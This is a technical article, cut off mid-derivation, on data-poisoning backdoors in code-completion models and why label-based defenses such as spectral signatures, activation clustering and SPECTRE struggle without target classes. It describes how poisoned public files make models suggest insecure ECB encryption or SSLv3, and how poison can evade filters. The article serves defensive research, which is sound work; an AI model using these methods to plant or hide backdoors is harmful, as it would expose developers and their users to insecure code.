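# Why backdoor defenses built around a target label fail for generative code completion

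## Code completion, planted backdoors and the search for poisoned training data

Code completion is a code editor feature that suggests how to continue the code a developer is writing. Older editors based their suggestions on the rules of the programming language, while newer ones use a language model that has learned likely continuations from very large collections of public code. Anyone can publish code, and an attacker who gets the right files into such a collection can plant a backdoor, which makes the model suggest insecure code in situations the attacker chooses and behave normally everywhere else.

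The natural defense is to find the poisoned files and remove them. Existing methods can work very well on image classifiers, for which the best known were developed, but they have done poorly on code-completion models. Researchers give different reasons for this.

### What a completion model learns

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the tokens so far. The editor's software produces a longer suggestion by repeatedly appending a likely token and running the model on the extended sequence.

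Training needs only files. At each position, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next more likely. Formally, it minimizes the sum over all positions of −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), where x_t is the token at position t.

*Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025) describes a production model that JetBrains, which makes programming editors, built this way. The model has 4 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, most of them from public code under permissive licenses. For half of the files, the developers split the text into a beginning, a middle and an end and moved the end to the front. The model still predicts one token at a time, but it learned to write the middle with the code on both sides as context. *Green AI* (2026) lists this "fill-in-the-middle" completion and left-to-right completion as the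 two main kinds. Fill-in-the-middle completion suits a developer who has written a function's first line and return statement and wants the body, a use that *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) mentions.

A classifier has a much narrower task. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines classification as predicting which of a set of discrete categories an input belongs to. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has ten categories (airplane, bird, cat and so on) with 5,000 training images each. Every image is labeled with its category, and the trained model outputs one of the ten.

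A source file has no label. The nearest equivalent is the next token, and a thousand-token file has about a thousand of those. There are also far more possible outputs than in classification. Mellum's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, which allows roughly 10^47 ten-token suggestions. Most of them are gibberish, but there are usually several correct ways to write the same code.

### Backdoors in classifiers and in completion models

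Backdoors were first studied in image classification, which still has the simplest examples. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) altered one pixel in images of airplanes, labeled them as birds and added them to the CIFAR-10 training data. A classifier trained with 250 of these images kept its normal accuracy of 92 to 93% on clean test images but assigned close to 90% of test images with the altered pixel to the attacker's class.

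The pixel is the trigger, the input feature that activates the backdoor. In a completion model, the attacker wants the model to output insecure code, called the payload, rather than a wrong category.

Most work on this subject uses the same example from cryptography. AES, the most widely used encryption standard, encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes. To encrypt anything longer, a programmer has to choose a mode, which is a rule for applying the cipher to a series of blocks. The simplest mode, Electronic Codebook (ECB), encrypts each block separately. Identical blocks of plaintext therefore produce identical blocks of ciphertext, so an eavesdropper without the key can see where the message repeats. NIST's *Announcement of Proposal to Revise Special Publication 800-38A* calls the use of ECB for confidential information a severe security vulnerability.

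In Python code, a single word often sets the encryption mode. After `AES.`, the programmer types `MODE_CBC`, which randomizes the ciphertext, or `MODE_ECB`, which does not. People tend to leave details like this to the editor.

Schuster, Song and colleagues (2021) showed in *You Autocomplete Me* that an attacker can control what a code completion model suggests through either model poisoning or data poisoning. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the trained model, for instance by controlling the server that trains it. In data poisoning, the attacker can only add files to the public repositories that supply the training data. Filtering is relevant only to data poisoning, because model poisoning gives the defender no poisoned files to look for.

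A data-poisoning attacker has no access to the training process beyond the data they poison and does not need to know the model's exact architecture. Most importantly, they cannot edit the victim's code. Someone attacking an image classifier can add a trigger pixel to the image they want misclassified, but a programmer using code completion would never type an attacker's secret marker. The trigger therefore has to be something victims already write, such as the line that sets an encryption mode. The payload also has to look plausible there, or nobody will accept it. ECB is plausible because programmers still choose it by mistake.

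Papers differ on what counts as a backdoor. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reserves "backdoor" for attacks with an inserted marker and uses "poisoning" where an ordinary context sets off the payload. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) counts the attack of Schuster and colleagues among the backdoors. This wider usage is more convenient because it lets "trigger" cover both inserted markers and ordinary coding contexts. The difference between the two still matters a good deal for detection, because a marker is something unusual that a defender can look for.

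### How well the attack worked

Schuster and colleagues trained two kinds of completion model on 2,800 popular Python repositories, with and without poisoned files. One was based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the other was Pythia, an older kind of network that Microsoft had used in its Visual Studio editor. The poison covered several payloads at once. To measure its effect, the researchers inserted lines that call for a security choice into test files.

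Before the attack, GPT-2 never ranked ECB first among its suggestions for the encryption mode. After it, ECB came first in 100% of cases, and the average probability the model gave it rose from 7.8% to 88.2%. A second payload, the obsolete SSLv3 protocol for secure connections, ranked first in 2.2% of cases before the attack and 90.5% after.

These percentages come from a simulated editor that first narrows the options to those the relevant software module offers. The 88.2% is thus ECB's share among a short list of possible completions, not the model's raw probability over its whole vocabulary. The simplification seems fair, since real editors also narrow the options like this.

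The attack barely changed the model's accuracy on ordinary code, so a general benchmark would not have revealed it to a developer. The clean GPT-2 model's top five suggestions included the right completion 92.7% of the time, compared with 92.6% to 92.9% for the poisoned models.

The attack's success varied. It almost never made ECB Pythia's top suggestion, although ECB did appear more often among the first five. Pythia learned the SSLv3 payload much better, so the failure probably comes from the particular combination of model and payload rather than from immunity in Pythia.

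Both models are old. The version of GPT-2 used here has a little over 100 million parameters, compared with Mellum's 4 billion, and JetBrains has since replaced Mellum with a successor that handles a broader set of language and programming tasks. But the problem persists in later models. Gao and colleagues reproduced the attack on CodeGen, a family of code models from Salesforce, and on seven newer models. Yan and colleagues tested a detection tool on 117 models, some as large as CodeLlama-34B, using four attacks from the literature.

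### Filtering the training data

A defender who knows that the poisoned files recommend ECB can search for `MODE_ECB`. Usually, though, defenders do not know the payload, and an attacker can choose from a long list of insecure habits. Honest programmers also write insecure code, so a match is weak evidence that someone planted it. Code scanners look for many known weaknesses at once and help against the simpler attacks, but Yan and colleagues point out that newer attacks disguise the payload well enough to get past standard scanners and human reviewers.

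Filtering by representation is meant to work without knowing the payload. A representation is the vector of internal activations that a model computes for an example. Mellum's hidden layers are 3,072 units wide, so its representation at a given token is a list of 3,072 numbers. Examples that the model processes in similar ways tend to have similar vectors. If poisoned examples share something that clean ones lack, and the model has learned to use it, their vectors may differ from the rest even when the files look harmless.

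Tran and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure with four steps:

1. Train a model on all the data, poison included.
2. Compute a representation of each training example and give it a score for how far it departs from the others.
3. Remove the examples with the highest scores.
4. Train a new model from scratch on what remains.

The first model serves only to find poisoned training data, and nobody deploys it. It may well contain the backdoor, and the method relies on it having learned something from the poison.

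The difficulty of finding poisoned examples depends heavily on the poisoning rate, usually written ε, which is their share of the data being inspected. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the 250 altered pictures made up about 5% of the class the attacker had assigned them to. Gao and colleagues, working with code, used 20 poisoned examples among 80,000 clean ones for most of their attacks, so ε was about 0.025%.

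Suppose that a filter goes through those 80,020 examples and flags 18 of the poisoned ones and 800 of the clean ones. Three numbers describe its performance:

- Recall is the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags: 18 of 20, or 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it wrongly flags: 800 of 80,000, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged examples that are in fact poisoned: 18 of 818, or 2.2%.

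The filter has excellent recall and a low false positive rate, but its precision is terrible because clean examples vastly outnumber poisoned ones, so even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms. With recall R, false positive rate F and a poisoned fraction ε of the corpus, precision equals εR / (εR + (1 − ε)F). If R and F stay the same but 4,000 of the 80,000 examples are poisoned, precision rises to 83%. A detector that did well in an experiment with plenty of poison can therefore be close to useless for identifying poisoned examples in a realistic corpus.

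Whether low precision matters depends on what the defender does with the flagged files. A defender who reads them all would have to go through about 45 for every poisoned one. Deleting them automatically would remove 1% of the clean data, which is probably tolerable, though losing half of it would not be. Recall alone is just as easy to misread, because a filter that flags half of all examples at random will catch about half of the poison, and one that flags everything has perfect recall. A filter does better than chance only if its recall is clearly above its false positive rate.

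The two poisoned examples that go undetected also matter. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that nearly the same number of poisoned examples was enough to compromise models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on 20 times more clean data. Those experiments did not test code completion, but if the result carries over, ε can shrink as the corpus grows without weakening the attack, and a filter has to reduce the number of remaining poisoned examples below what the attack needs. NIST warns that finding poisoned data in a large training corpus may be very difficult.

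On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues' procedure removed many, and often all, of the poisoned images. The retrained classifier misclassified images containing the trigger at a rate within 1% of that of a classifier trained on clean data. But when Schuster and colleagues tried this method and a related one on their poisoned completion models, both flagged much of the legitimate code and missed many of the poisoned files. Five years later, Gao and colleagues found that clustering the representations of newer models still failed to separate poisoned code from clean code.

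Filters that work on classifiers do badly on code completion, possibly because the class labels are missing. Tran and colleagues score images one class at a time, comparing images labeled as birds only with each other, and source files have no such classes. But the two settings also differ in the kind of trigger, the amount of poison and the way researchers set up the detectors, and any of these could account for some or all of the failure.

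## How defenses for classifiers use the target label

Attackers who backdoor an image classifier usually relabel the pictures they alter. For example, they might change one pixel in pictures of trucks and add them to the training data labeled "deer." "Deer" is then the target label, the class the attacker wants the trained model to assign to any picture with that altered pixel.

This leaves two traces in the data. The poisoned pictures are all labeled as deer, and the label is wrong for each of them because they show trucks. Most defenses rely on at least one of these traces, but an attack can avoid one and still leave the other, so it helps to treat them as separate assumptions. The shared-class assumption is that the poisoned examples all have the same label, and the contradiction assumption is that their content does not fit that label.

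A shared target label helps the defender mainly because it concentrates the poison in one class. If 250 truck images in CIFAR-10 are poisoned and labeled deer, they make up 0.5% of the training images but about 5% of the images labeled deer. The clean images in that class also vary less than the training set as a whole. A mismatch between an image and its label helps too, because the defender can check each example for it, whatever labels the other poisoned examples carry.

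### Spectral signatures

In the procedure of Tran and colleagues, the defender scores and removes examples as follows for each label y:

1. Take the n training examples labeled y and compute a representation R(x_i) of each, a vector of d numbers.
2. Average the n vectors to get R̂, and subtract R̂ from each of them. The centered vectors form the rows of an n × d matrix M.
3. Find the top right singular vector v of M. This is a vector of length 1 that points in the direction along which the centered vectors vary most.
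4. Give example i the score τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̂) · v)², its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the poisoned examples expected.

Retraining follows once every label is done.

The defender has to supply the expected amount of poison, ε, as an upper bound. The factor of 1.5 leaves room for clean examples that happen to score high. Since the defender does not know the target label, the algorithm removes the same number of examples from every class. With 5,000 images per class and ε at 5%, it removes 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all. If the removed images include all 250 poisoned ones, precision is 67% within the target class but under 7% overall. The filter also removes 7% of the clean data, which had no visible effect on accuracy in the experiments.

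A lemma gives a condition under which such scores can separate two groups. Let D be the distribution of clean representations in a class and W the distribution of poisoned ones, with means μ_D and μ_W. The poison makes up a share ε of the class, with ε below 1/2, so the class as a whole follows the mixture F = (1 − ε)D + εW. Suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. Then D and W are "spectrally separable" if

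‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

The left side is the squared distance between the two means. Separability depends on how far each example lies from the mean of F along F's direction of greatest variance. The clean and poisoned examples are separable if, for some threshold t, less than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie farther out than t and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned ones lie closer in. At ε = 5%, a cutoff at t would catch more than 95% of the poisoned examples and less than 5% of the clean ones.

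The proof starts from the covariance of the mixture, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. With Δ = μ_D − μ_W, it equals

Σ_F = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ,

where Σ_D and Σ_W are the covariances of the two groups. Together the first two terms contribute at most σ² in any direction. The last term comes entirely from the gap between the means and adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along the line that joins them. Under the lemma's condition, that is more than 3σ². The direction of greatest variance therefore has to lie fairly close to this line, and the poisoned examples stand out along it. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how many points can lie far from their own mean, supplies the threshold.

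The rarer the poison, the larger the gap the condition requires. The means have to be about 8σ apart at ε = 10% and about 11σ apart at 5%, so it matters that ε is a share of one class rather than of the whole dataset. But the condition is only sufficient, so a smaller gap may still be enough in practice, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constant.

The lemma does not require the labels to be wrong. Wrong labels matter only in explaining why the gap should be so large. A classifier cannot learn from the content of an airplane picture that its label is "bird", so it has to rely on the trigger, and its representations amplify whatever it relies on. Tran and colleagues also attribute the strong signal to the changed label. When they tried the method on raw pixels, the signal was too weak to detect, so the amplification seems necessary.

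The CIFAR-10 experiments used a ResNet, a standard type of image network, and took representations from near its end. They covered eight pairs of classes, such as airplanes relabeled as birds and horses relabeled as deer. The trigger was a pixel, an X or an L, and the poison amounted to 5% or 10% of the target class. Adding the relabeled airplanes to the birds raised the largest singular value of M, which measures the spread along v, from 1,194 to 1,613, but raised the second largest only from 1,116 to 1,207.

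The filter did worst in one run on the bird class, where it missed 57 of 250 poisoned images. That run also had the weakest backdoor, with an attack success rate of 74% before filtering. For the next weakest backdoor, at 83%, the filter missed 24 poisoned images. So the method may work less well on backdoors that the model has only partly learned. Even so, retraining reduced the success rate of the 74% backdoor to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a model trained on clean data.

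Since the method compares examples within a class, a varied class could hide the poison. Tran and colleagues tested this by merging cats and dogs into a class called "pets" and poisoning it with automobiles. The filter removed every poisoned automobile in all the runs they report. When they put poisoned pets into the automobile class instead, at most six remained after filtering. A class therefore doesn't have to be very uniform for the filter to work, although cats and dogs are similar enough that this is a mild test.

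### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) look for a second cluster of activations within each class. They train a model on the untrusted data, record its last hidden layer's activations for each training example, and group the examples by predicted label. A model that has learned the backdoor predicts the target label for poisoned examples, so they are grouped into the target class.

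Distances become less informative in high-dimensional spaces, so the researchers first reduce each activation vector to 10 numbers with independent component analysis, which finds directions that vary as independently as possible. Then they split each class in two with k-means (k = 2). This algorithm places two centers, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each center to the average of its examples, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

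K-means splits even a clean class into two clusters, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues propose three tests for this.

*Exclusionary reclassification* trains a new model without the suspicious cluster, then uses it to classify the examples in that cluster. Let l be the number of examples that the new model assigns to their given label, and p the number that it assigns to the most common other class. If l/p is above a threshold, by default 1, the cluster counts as clean. In a poisoned cluster, the new model should classify most of the trucks labeled deer as trucks, which makes l/p small.

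The *relative size* test needs no retraining. A clean class tends to split into two clusters of similar size, whereas a class with 15% poison splits into clusters holding 15% and 85% of its samples. A defender who believes the attacker could not have poisoned more than, say, 20% of a class can treat any cluster below that size as poison.

The *silhouette score* measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each example, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b its average distance to the members of the other cluster. Its score is (b − a)/max(a, b), and the score for the class is the average over its examples. Values near 1 mean the clusters are tight and well separated, and values near 0 mean they overlap. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, above which the smaller cluster is probably poison.

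They tested the method on three datasets. In MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, they altered a few pixels in the corner of some images and labeled those images one digit too high. In LISA, which contains traffic signs, they put a sticky note on stop signs and labeled them as speed limit signs. In the third dataset, movie reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, they added an invented signature to positive reviews and labeled them negative.

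With 10% of each digit class poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99.96%. Clustering the raw pixels gave only 58.6% accuracy and an F1 score of 15.8%. On the traffic signs, the method made no mistakes with 15% or 33% of the class poisoned. Lower rates weren't tested because the backdoor didn't work at 10% or less. The method also made no mistakes on the reviews, with 10% of the negative class poisoned.

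These figures describe only the clustering. A defender still has to decide which cluster to remove, and exclusionary reclassification was the best of the three tests for this. Across ten classes, each tested with and without poison, the highest ratio for a poisoned cluster was 0.13 and the lowest for a clean one was 3.54, so the default threshold of 1 always separated the two.

The other two tests were less reliable. Clean images of the digit 4 split 30/70, almost the same as the 29/71 split for the warning-sign class with 30% poison. The silhouette score for warning signs was 0.09 both with and without poison.

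Activation clustering relies on a shared class to group the examples. It doesn't need a single target label, since Chen and colleagues poisoned all ten digit classes at once. But the poison has to make up a noticeable share of whichever class it is in, and the shares in their experiments were large, from 10% to 33%.

Contradiction plays a bigger part here than in the lemma. Chen and colleagues suggest that the clusters separate because poisoned examples still resemble the class they came from, and the model had to learn to tell that class from the target class. It does not have to separate ordinary variants of one class. When they merged 7s, 8s and 9s into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, the poisoned examples separated from the rest, while the 7s, 8s and 9s stayed much closer together. Exclusionary reclassification tests for contradiction directly, whereas relative size and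 the silhouette score do not examine content.

### Checks of the content against the label

Label-consistency checks look for examples that don't match their labels. These checks need labels, but the poisoned examples don't all have to have the same one, so the checks could catch a truck labeled "deer" and a frog labeled "ship" equally well.

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) compares each training example with its k nearest neighbors. If the share of neighbors with the most common label reaches a threshold η, set between 0.5 and 1, the example gets that label. The idea is that mislabeled examples tend to lie far from genuine examples with the same label and close to genuine examples of another class.

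Relabeling was tested against an attack that flips labels to make a simple two-class model less accurate overall, not against a backdoor. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the error by 2.8 on breast cancer data, 6.0 on images of the digits 1 and 7, and 4.5 on spam. Relabeling brought the error back to about its clean level on the cancer and spam data and close to it on the digits. It slightly increased the error when there was no attack, probably because it relabeled some genuine examples.

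Voting among nearest neighbors can fail against a backdoor because poisoned examples with the same trigger may have similar representations. They also share a label, so they count as votes for each other's label. In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) recommend making k more than twice the number of poisoned examples so that they cannot form a majority. For 250 poisoned images, k would have to be over 500.

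Another approach uses a model that has not learned from the poison. Exclusionary reclassification does this for a whole cluster. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, did it for individual images by training a classifier on 1,024 clean ones. They then measured its loss on 50,000 training images, 100 of which were poisoned. The loss is high when the classifier gives the stated label a low probability. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 poisoned ones, whereas a random 300 would include fewer than one on average. This crude check therefore helps considerably, although it missed about 80% of the poison.

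The judge can also be a large general-purpose model. *VDC* (2023) uses one that handles both images and text to check whether a picture matches its label. Because the model can already recognize a deer, for example, the defender doesn't need clean examples from the same dataset. But this check can only help if the picture and its label disagree.

### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, examine the finished model instead of the training data. A backdoor gives inputs from every class a shortcut into the target class, so a very small change should be enough to move them there. For each label y_t in turn, the defender searches for the smallest trigger that makes clean images from other classes come out as y_t. The search minimizes

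ℓ(y_t, f(A(x, m, Δ))) + λ|m|

over a set of clean images x. Here Δ is a pattern of colors (not the difference in means from the lemma), and m is a mask that sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. A(x, m, Δ) is the image with the trigger added, f is the model, and ℓ is the loss for failing to predict y_t. The term |m| is the total size of the mask, and λ sets how heavily the search penalizes large triggers.

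The result is one candidate trigger per label. The defender flags a label as infected if its trigger is smaller than the median size by more than two typical deviations. In tests on six backdoored models that recognized digits, traffic signs or faces, this method always flagged the true target label. It also flagged 23 uninfected labels in a face recognition model with 1,283 labels, and one in another face model. No label in the corresponding clean models crossed the threshold.

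The method assumes that triggered inputs share a target label, and it compares that label with the others. When the researchers infected more than 8 of the 43 classes in the traffic sign model, the search still found the right trigger for every infected label, but small triggers were no longer unusual enough for the comparison to detect. The basic method also fails when a backdoor affects inputs from only one source class. The defender then has to search every pair of source and target labels, which multiplies the work by the number of classes.

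The search works the same way whether or not the poisoned training images had wrong labels, because the defender never looks at those images. For the same reason, the method doesn't identify the poisoned files. Wang and colleagues repaired the model directly by training it on images that contain the recovered trigger but have correct labels. This reduced attack success from over 97% to under 7% in all six models.

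### Clean-label poisoning

In clean-label poisoning, every poisoned example has a label that a human would call correct. Turner and colleagues found that a clean-label backdoor hardly works if the attacker simply adds the trigger to images that already belong to the target class. Even with a quarter of the class poisoned, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The model can recognize a deer by its shape, so training on these images does little to make it rely on the trigger.

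They got around this by making the images harder for a model to classify while keeping them recognizable to people, so the model had to rely on the trigger. With one version of the attack, 75 such images, or 1.5% of a class, produced a success rate above 50% for half of the classes. All the poisoned images were still in the target class, but a person comparing images with labels would have found nothing wrong. The shared-class assumption therefore held but the contradiction assumption failed, even in the kind of image classifier the defenses were built for.

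However, a label that looks right to a person may differ from a model's prediction. During training, the poisoned images had about the same loss as clean ones, and often a lower one, so the loss of the model being trained would not reveal them. But their loss stayed high when Turner and colleagues removed the trigger. A model trained without the poison might therefore misclassify some of these images, and exclusionary reclassification could then detect them. Turner and colleagues did not test this.

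Peri and colleagues show that a disagreement of this kind can be enough for detection. They studied clean-label attacks that use no trigger and try to make the model misclassify one particular test image, such as an airplane as a frog. The poisoned images look like frogs to people, but the attacker has altered them so that their representations lie close to the airplane's and conflict with their frog labels. The defense drops any image whose label isn't the most common among its k nearest neighbors in representation space. It removed 799 of 800 poisoned images in one attack and all 510 in another, along with 0.6% and 4.3% of the clean images. Peri and colleagues warn that the defense may do worse against attacks that don't produce this pattern.

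A trigger can also be an ordinary object. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto training pictures of cats and left the labels alone. The resulting model tended to classify any picture with an added hat as a cat. They also describe backdoors that nobody planted, such as a tennis ball that makes a model predict "tennis ball" whatever else is in the picture. They argue that a trigger is just another feature of the data, so a defender who assumes nothing about the data or the attack cannot tell poison from a natural pattern. Spectral signatures and activation clustering, for example, assume that poisoned and clean representations are separable, and an attacker who knows this can design poison to blend in.

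### SPECTRE

Spectral signatures can fail even when the poison is clearly separate from the clean data. The direction of greatest variance may reflect an ordinary difference among deer images, such as pose or background, while the poison stands out along a direction in which clean deer images vary little. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong et al., 2021) addresses this by rescaling the data before looking for outliers.

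They first estimate the mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ of the clean representations using robust statistics, which are designed to give good estimates even when some data are corrupt. They then replace each representation h with h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(h − μ̂). This step, called whitening, gives the clean data roughly equal variance in every direction. If the variance in some direction is still unusually high, the poison is probably the cause.

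The representations had 4,096 dimensions, and robust estimation in that many dimensions needs far more examples than the 5,000 images in each class. The algorithm therefore projects the data onto fewer dimensions and sets their number separately for each dataset.

They score each example with

τ_i = h̃_iᵀ Q h̃_i / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I)/(‖Σ̃‖₂ − 1)).

Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened data, poison included, and I is the identity matrix, which is roughly what the covariance would be without poison. ‖Σ̃‖₂ is the largest variance in any direction, and Tr(Q) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Q. Q gives more weight to directions with excess variance, and α controls how much more. At α = 0, all directions count equally. As α grows, the score approaches the squared projection onto the direction of largest variance, as in the original method. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, then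 remove the top 1.5ε as before.

The researchers compared SPECTRE with the original spectral method and a form of activation clustering. They gave the clustering method an advantage by telling it which cluster to remove images from. With 500 truck images labeled as deer and a one-pixel trigger, the original spectral method cut attack success from 94% to 0.4%. With 250, success was still 88% after filtering, compared with 89% without a defense. With 125, it rose from 63% to 83% because the filter removed clean images and left the poisoned ones. SPECTRE reduced attack success to 0.1% or less in all three cases, while success with clustering was above 80%.

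The failure at 250 images is surprising because Tran and colleagues, who also used CIFAR-10 and similar networks, removed nearly all the poison in most of their runs with that many images. The choice of classes and trigger may matter more than their original results suggest.

Hayase and colleagues also ran the three methods on the clean-label attacks of Turner and colleagues, again with deer as the target. The table shows how many poisoned images each method removed.

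| How the attacker made the images harder to classify | Poisoned images | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes, limited in total size | 250 | 250 | 140 | 250 |
| | 125 | 1 | 17 | 125 |
| | 62 | 0 | 5 | 62 |
| Small pixel changes, limited at each pixel | 250 | 250 | 245 | 250 |
| | 125 | 0 | 24 | 125 |
| | 62 | 0 | 5 | 62 |
| Blending with another class by a generative model | 250 | 47 | 78 | 250 |
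| | 125 | 28 | 20 | 125 |
| | 62 | 0 | 2 | 62 |

In the rows with 125 poisoned images, each method removed 188 images. Removing 188 images from the class at random would have caught about five poisoned ones, so the original spectral method did worse than chance in two of those three rows.

But it caught all 250 poisoned images in two of the clean-label attacks, after failing against 250 clearly mislabeled trucks. Poisoned images can therefore have a spectral signature even when their labels are correct, and mislabeling them doesn't guarantee a signature that the original method can find. This fits the lemma, which requires only a large enough gap between two groups. In these clean-label attacks, the gap probably comes from the model's heavy reliance on the trigger.

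SPECTRE therefore doesn't need contradiction, but it relies on the shared class even more than the original method does. It estimates what clean data look like from the images in a single class, and it must find the target label before it removes anything. It does this by running on each class in turn and picking the one with the highest average score. It picked the correct label for every attack with a success rate above 33%.

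## The view that detection fails because completion has no target class

According to one explanation, the defenses fail because they have no classes to work with. Spectral signatures, activation clustering, label-consistency checks and Neural Cleanse all start from a list of labels, and source files don't come with one. To use these methods on completion data, a defender must either treat the whole corpus as a single group or find a substitute for the label. Using a single group hides the poisoned files in a much larger and more varied set, and on this view no substitute does everything a label does.

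### Who makes the argument

No paper seems to make this argument in full for filtering completion data. Several make parts of it, and the rest follows from the definitions of the methods.

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi give an early version of this view in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020). They list three obstacles to using spectral signatures on code. One is that the method's original evaluation assumed a known target, which they could not assume for models whose outputs may be sequences. However, the spectral signatures algorithm, by Tran and colleagues, needs only a list of classes to go through, not the target itself.

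Later papers on large language models (LLMs) mostly attribute the failure of detection to the size of the output space. Wang, Zhang and colleagues write that most existing defenses were built for classification and are ineffective against the "vast output space" of LLMs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, discuss detectors that track changes in a poisoned classifier's prediction probabilities. They consider these unsuitable for generation, because a backdoor in a generator produces malicious text instead of changing a predicted class.

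Shen, Cheng and colleagues give the most detailed version of this view in *BAIT*, where they point out that a defender can try every class but not every possible sequence of tokens. Their argument is about trigger inversion, the kind of search that Neural Cleanse performs on a trained model, not about filtering training data.

The 2026 papers on code models give other reasons why detection fails. Yan and colleagues note that the same vulnerable logic can be written in many ways, while unpoisoned code is often repetitive, so similar outputs don't reliably indicate poisoning. Gao and colleagues say that clustering fails because attackers design poisoned code to look benign. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) attributes the limited performance of methods like activation clustering to the syntax of code. It also mentions a trigger-inversion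 defense for code models that handles classification and retrieval but not generation, which is closer to the missing-class argument.

If the argument is right, the obstacle is the task, not the language model. In *CSO-LLM*, Li and Yang (2026) adapt a class-based detector to LLMs by treating them as classifiers. They report strong detection and accurate trigger recovery on several classification tasks, even though there are up to 150,000^k possible triggers of k tokens. An LLM used for classification still has a target label for the defender to look for, which code completion lacks.

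### The lemma with and without labels

Grouping by label raises ε and removes the differences between classes from the data that a spectral filter examines. Both changes reduce the distance between the two means that the lemma of Tran and colleagues requires. The lemma guarantees separability once the means are at least σ√(6/ε) apart, where σ² again bounds the variance of each group.

Adding 500 poisoned images to one CIFAR-10 class brings that class to 5,500 images, so ε is 9.1% and the means have to be about 8.1σ apart. Without labels, the same 500 images are part of a pool of 50,500, so ε falls to 0.99% and the required gap rises to 24.6σ.

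The table also includes Gao and colleagues' standard corpus and their enlarged one, which has a hundred times as much clean data and the same amount of poison.

| Examples inspected together | Poisoned | Total | ε | Gap that guarantees separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One CIFAR-10 class | 500 | 5,500 | 9.1% | 8.1σ |
| All of CIFAR-10 | 500 | 50,500 | 0.99% | 24.6σ |
| Standard code corpus | 20 | 80,020 | 0.025% | 155σ |
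| Enlarged code corpus | 20 | 8,000,020 | 0.00025% | 1,549σ |

The last row matters because an attacker may not need more poisoned data for a larger corpus, in which case the guaranteed gap grows with the square root of the corpus size.

These figures are for a fixed σ, but pooling the classes also increases σ. For C equally large classes whose means are all a distance D apart, pooling adds D²/(2C) to the variance in the directions along which the means differ. Suppose that each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes has variance σ² in every direction and that their means are 10σ apart. Pooling then raises the variance in those directions from σ² to 6σ², and the required gap from 24.6 to about 60 times the original σ. A trained classifier is likely to have well-separated classes, because it was trained to separate them.

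### What the lemma leaves open

The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and measurements by Tran and colleagues suggest that it is quite loose. Adding 500 relabeled airplanes to the bird class moved the class's average representation by 6.19. The airplanes made up one eleventh of the enlarged class, so their mean must have been about 11 × 6.19, or 68, from the birds' mean.

The clean birds had a standard deviation of about 17 along their most variable direction, so the gap is at most 4σ, about half of what the lemma requires. For automobiles labeled as cats, the same calculation gives at most 5.6σ. Yet the filter missed at most seven poisoned images in every reported run that used the same type of network and had 500 poisoned images in one of these two classes.

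Pooling still causes a problem for the method, despite the lemma's guarantee. The filter scores examples along v, the direction of greatest variance, so it can find the poisoned examples only if they add enough variance to pull v toward them. Within the bird class, the airplanes added a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², or about 384, along the line between the two means. The clean birds' largest variance in any direction was smaller, at about 285.

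If the airplanes were equally far from the mean of a pool of 50,500 images, they would add only about 46. The differences between ten classes would probably add much more. In that case, v would align with one of those differences, and the poisoned images would get unremarkable scores.

SPECTRE's whitening step should help here, and pooling gives it more examples for estimating how clean data vary, but whitening doesn't raise ε.

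Activation clustering has a similar problem. K-means looks for the split that leaves points closest to the centers of their own groups. Splitting the data into groups of n₁ and n₂ points with centers a distance d apart reduces the total squared distance by

n₁n₂d² / (n₁ + n₂).

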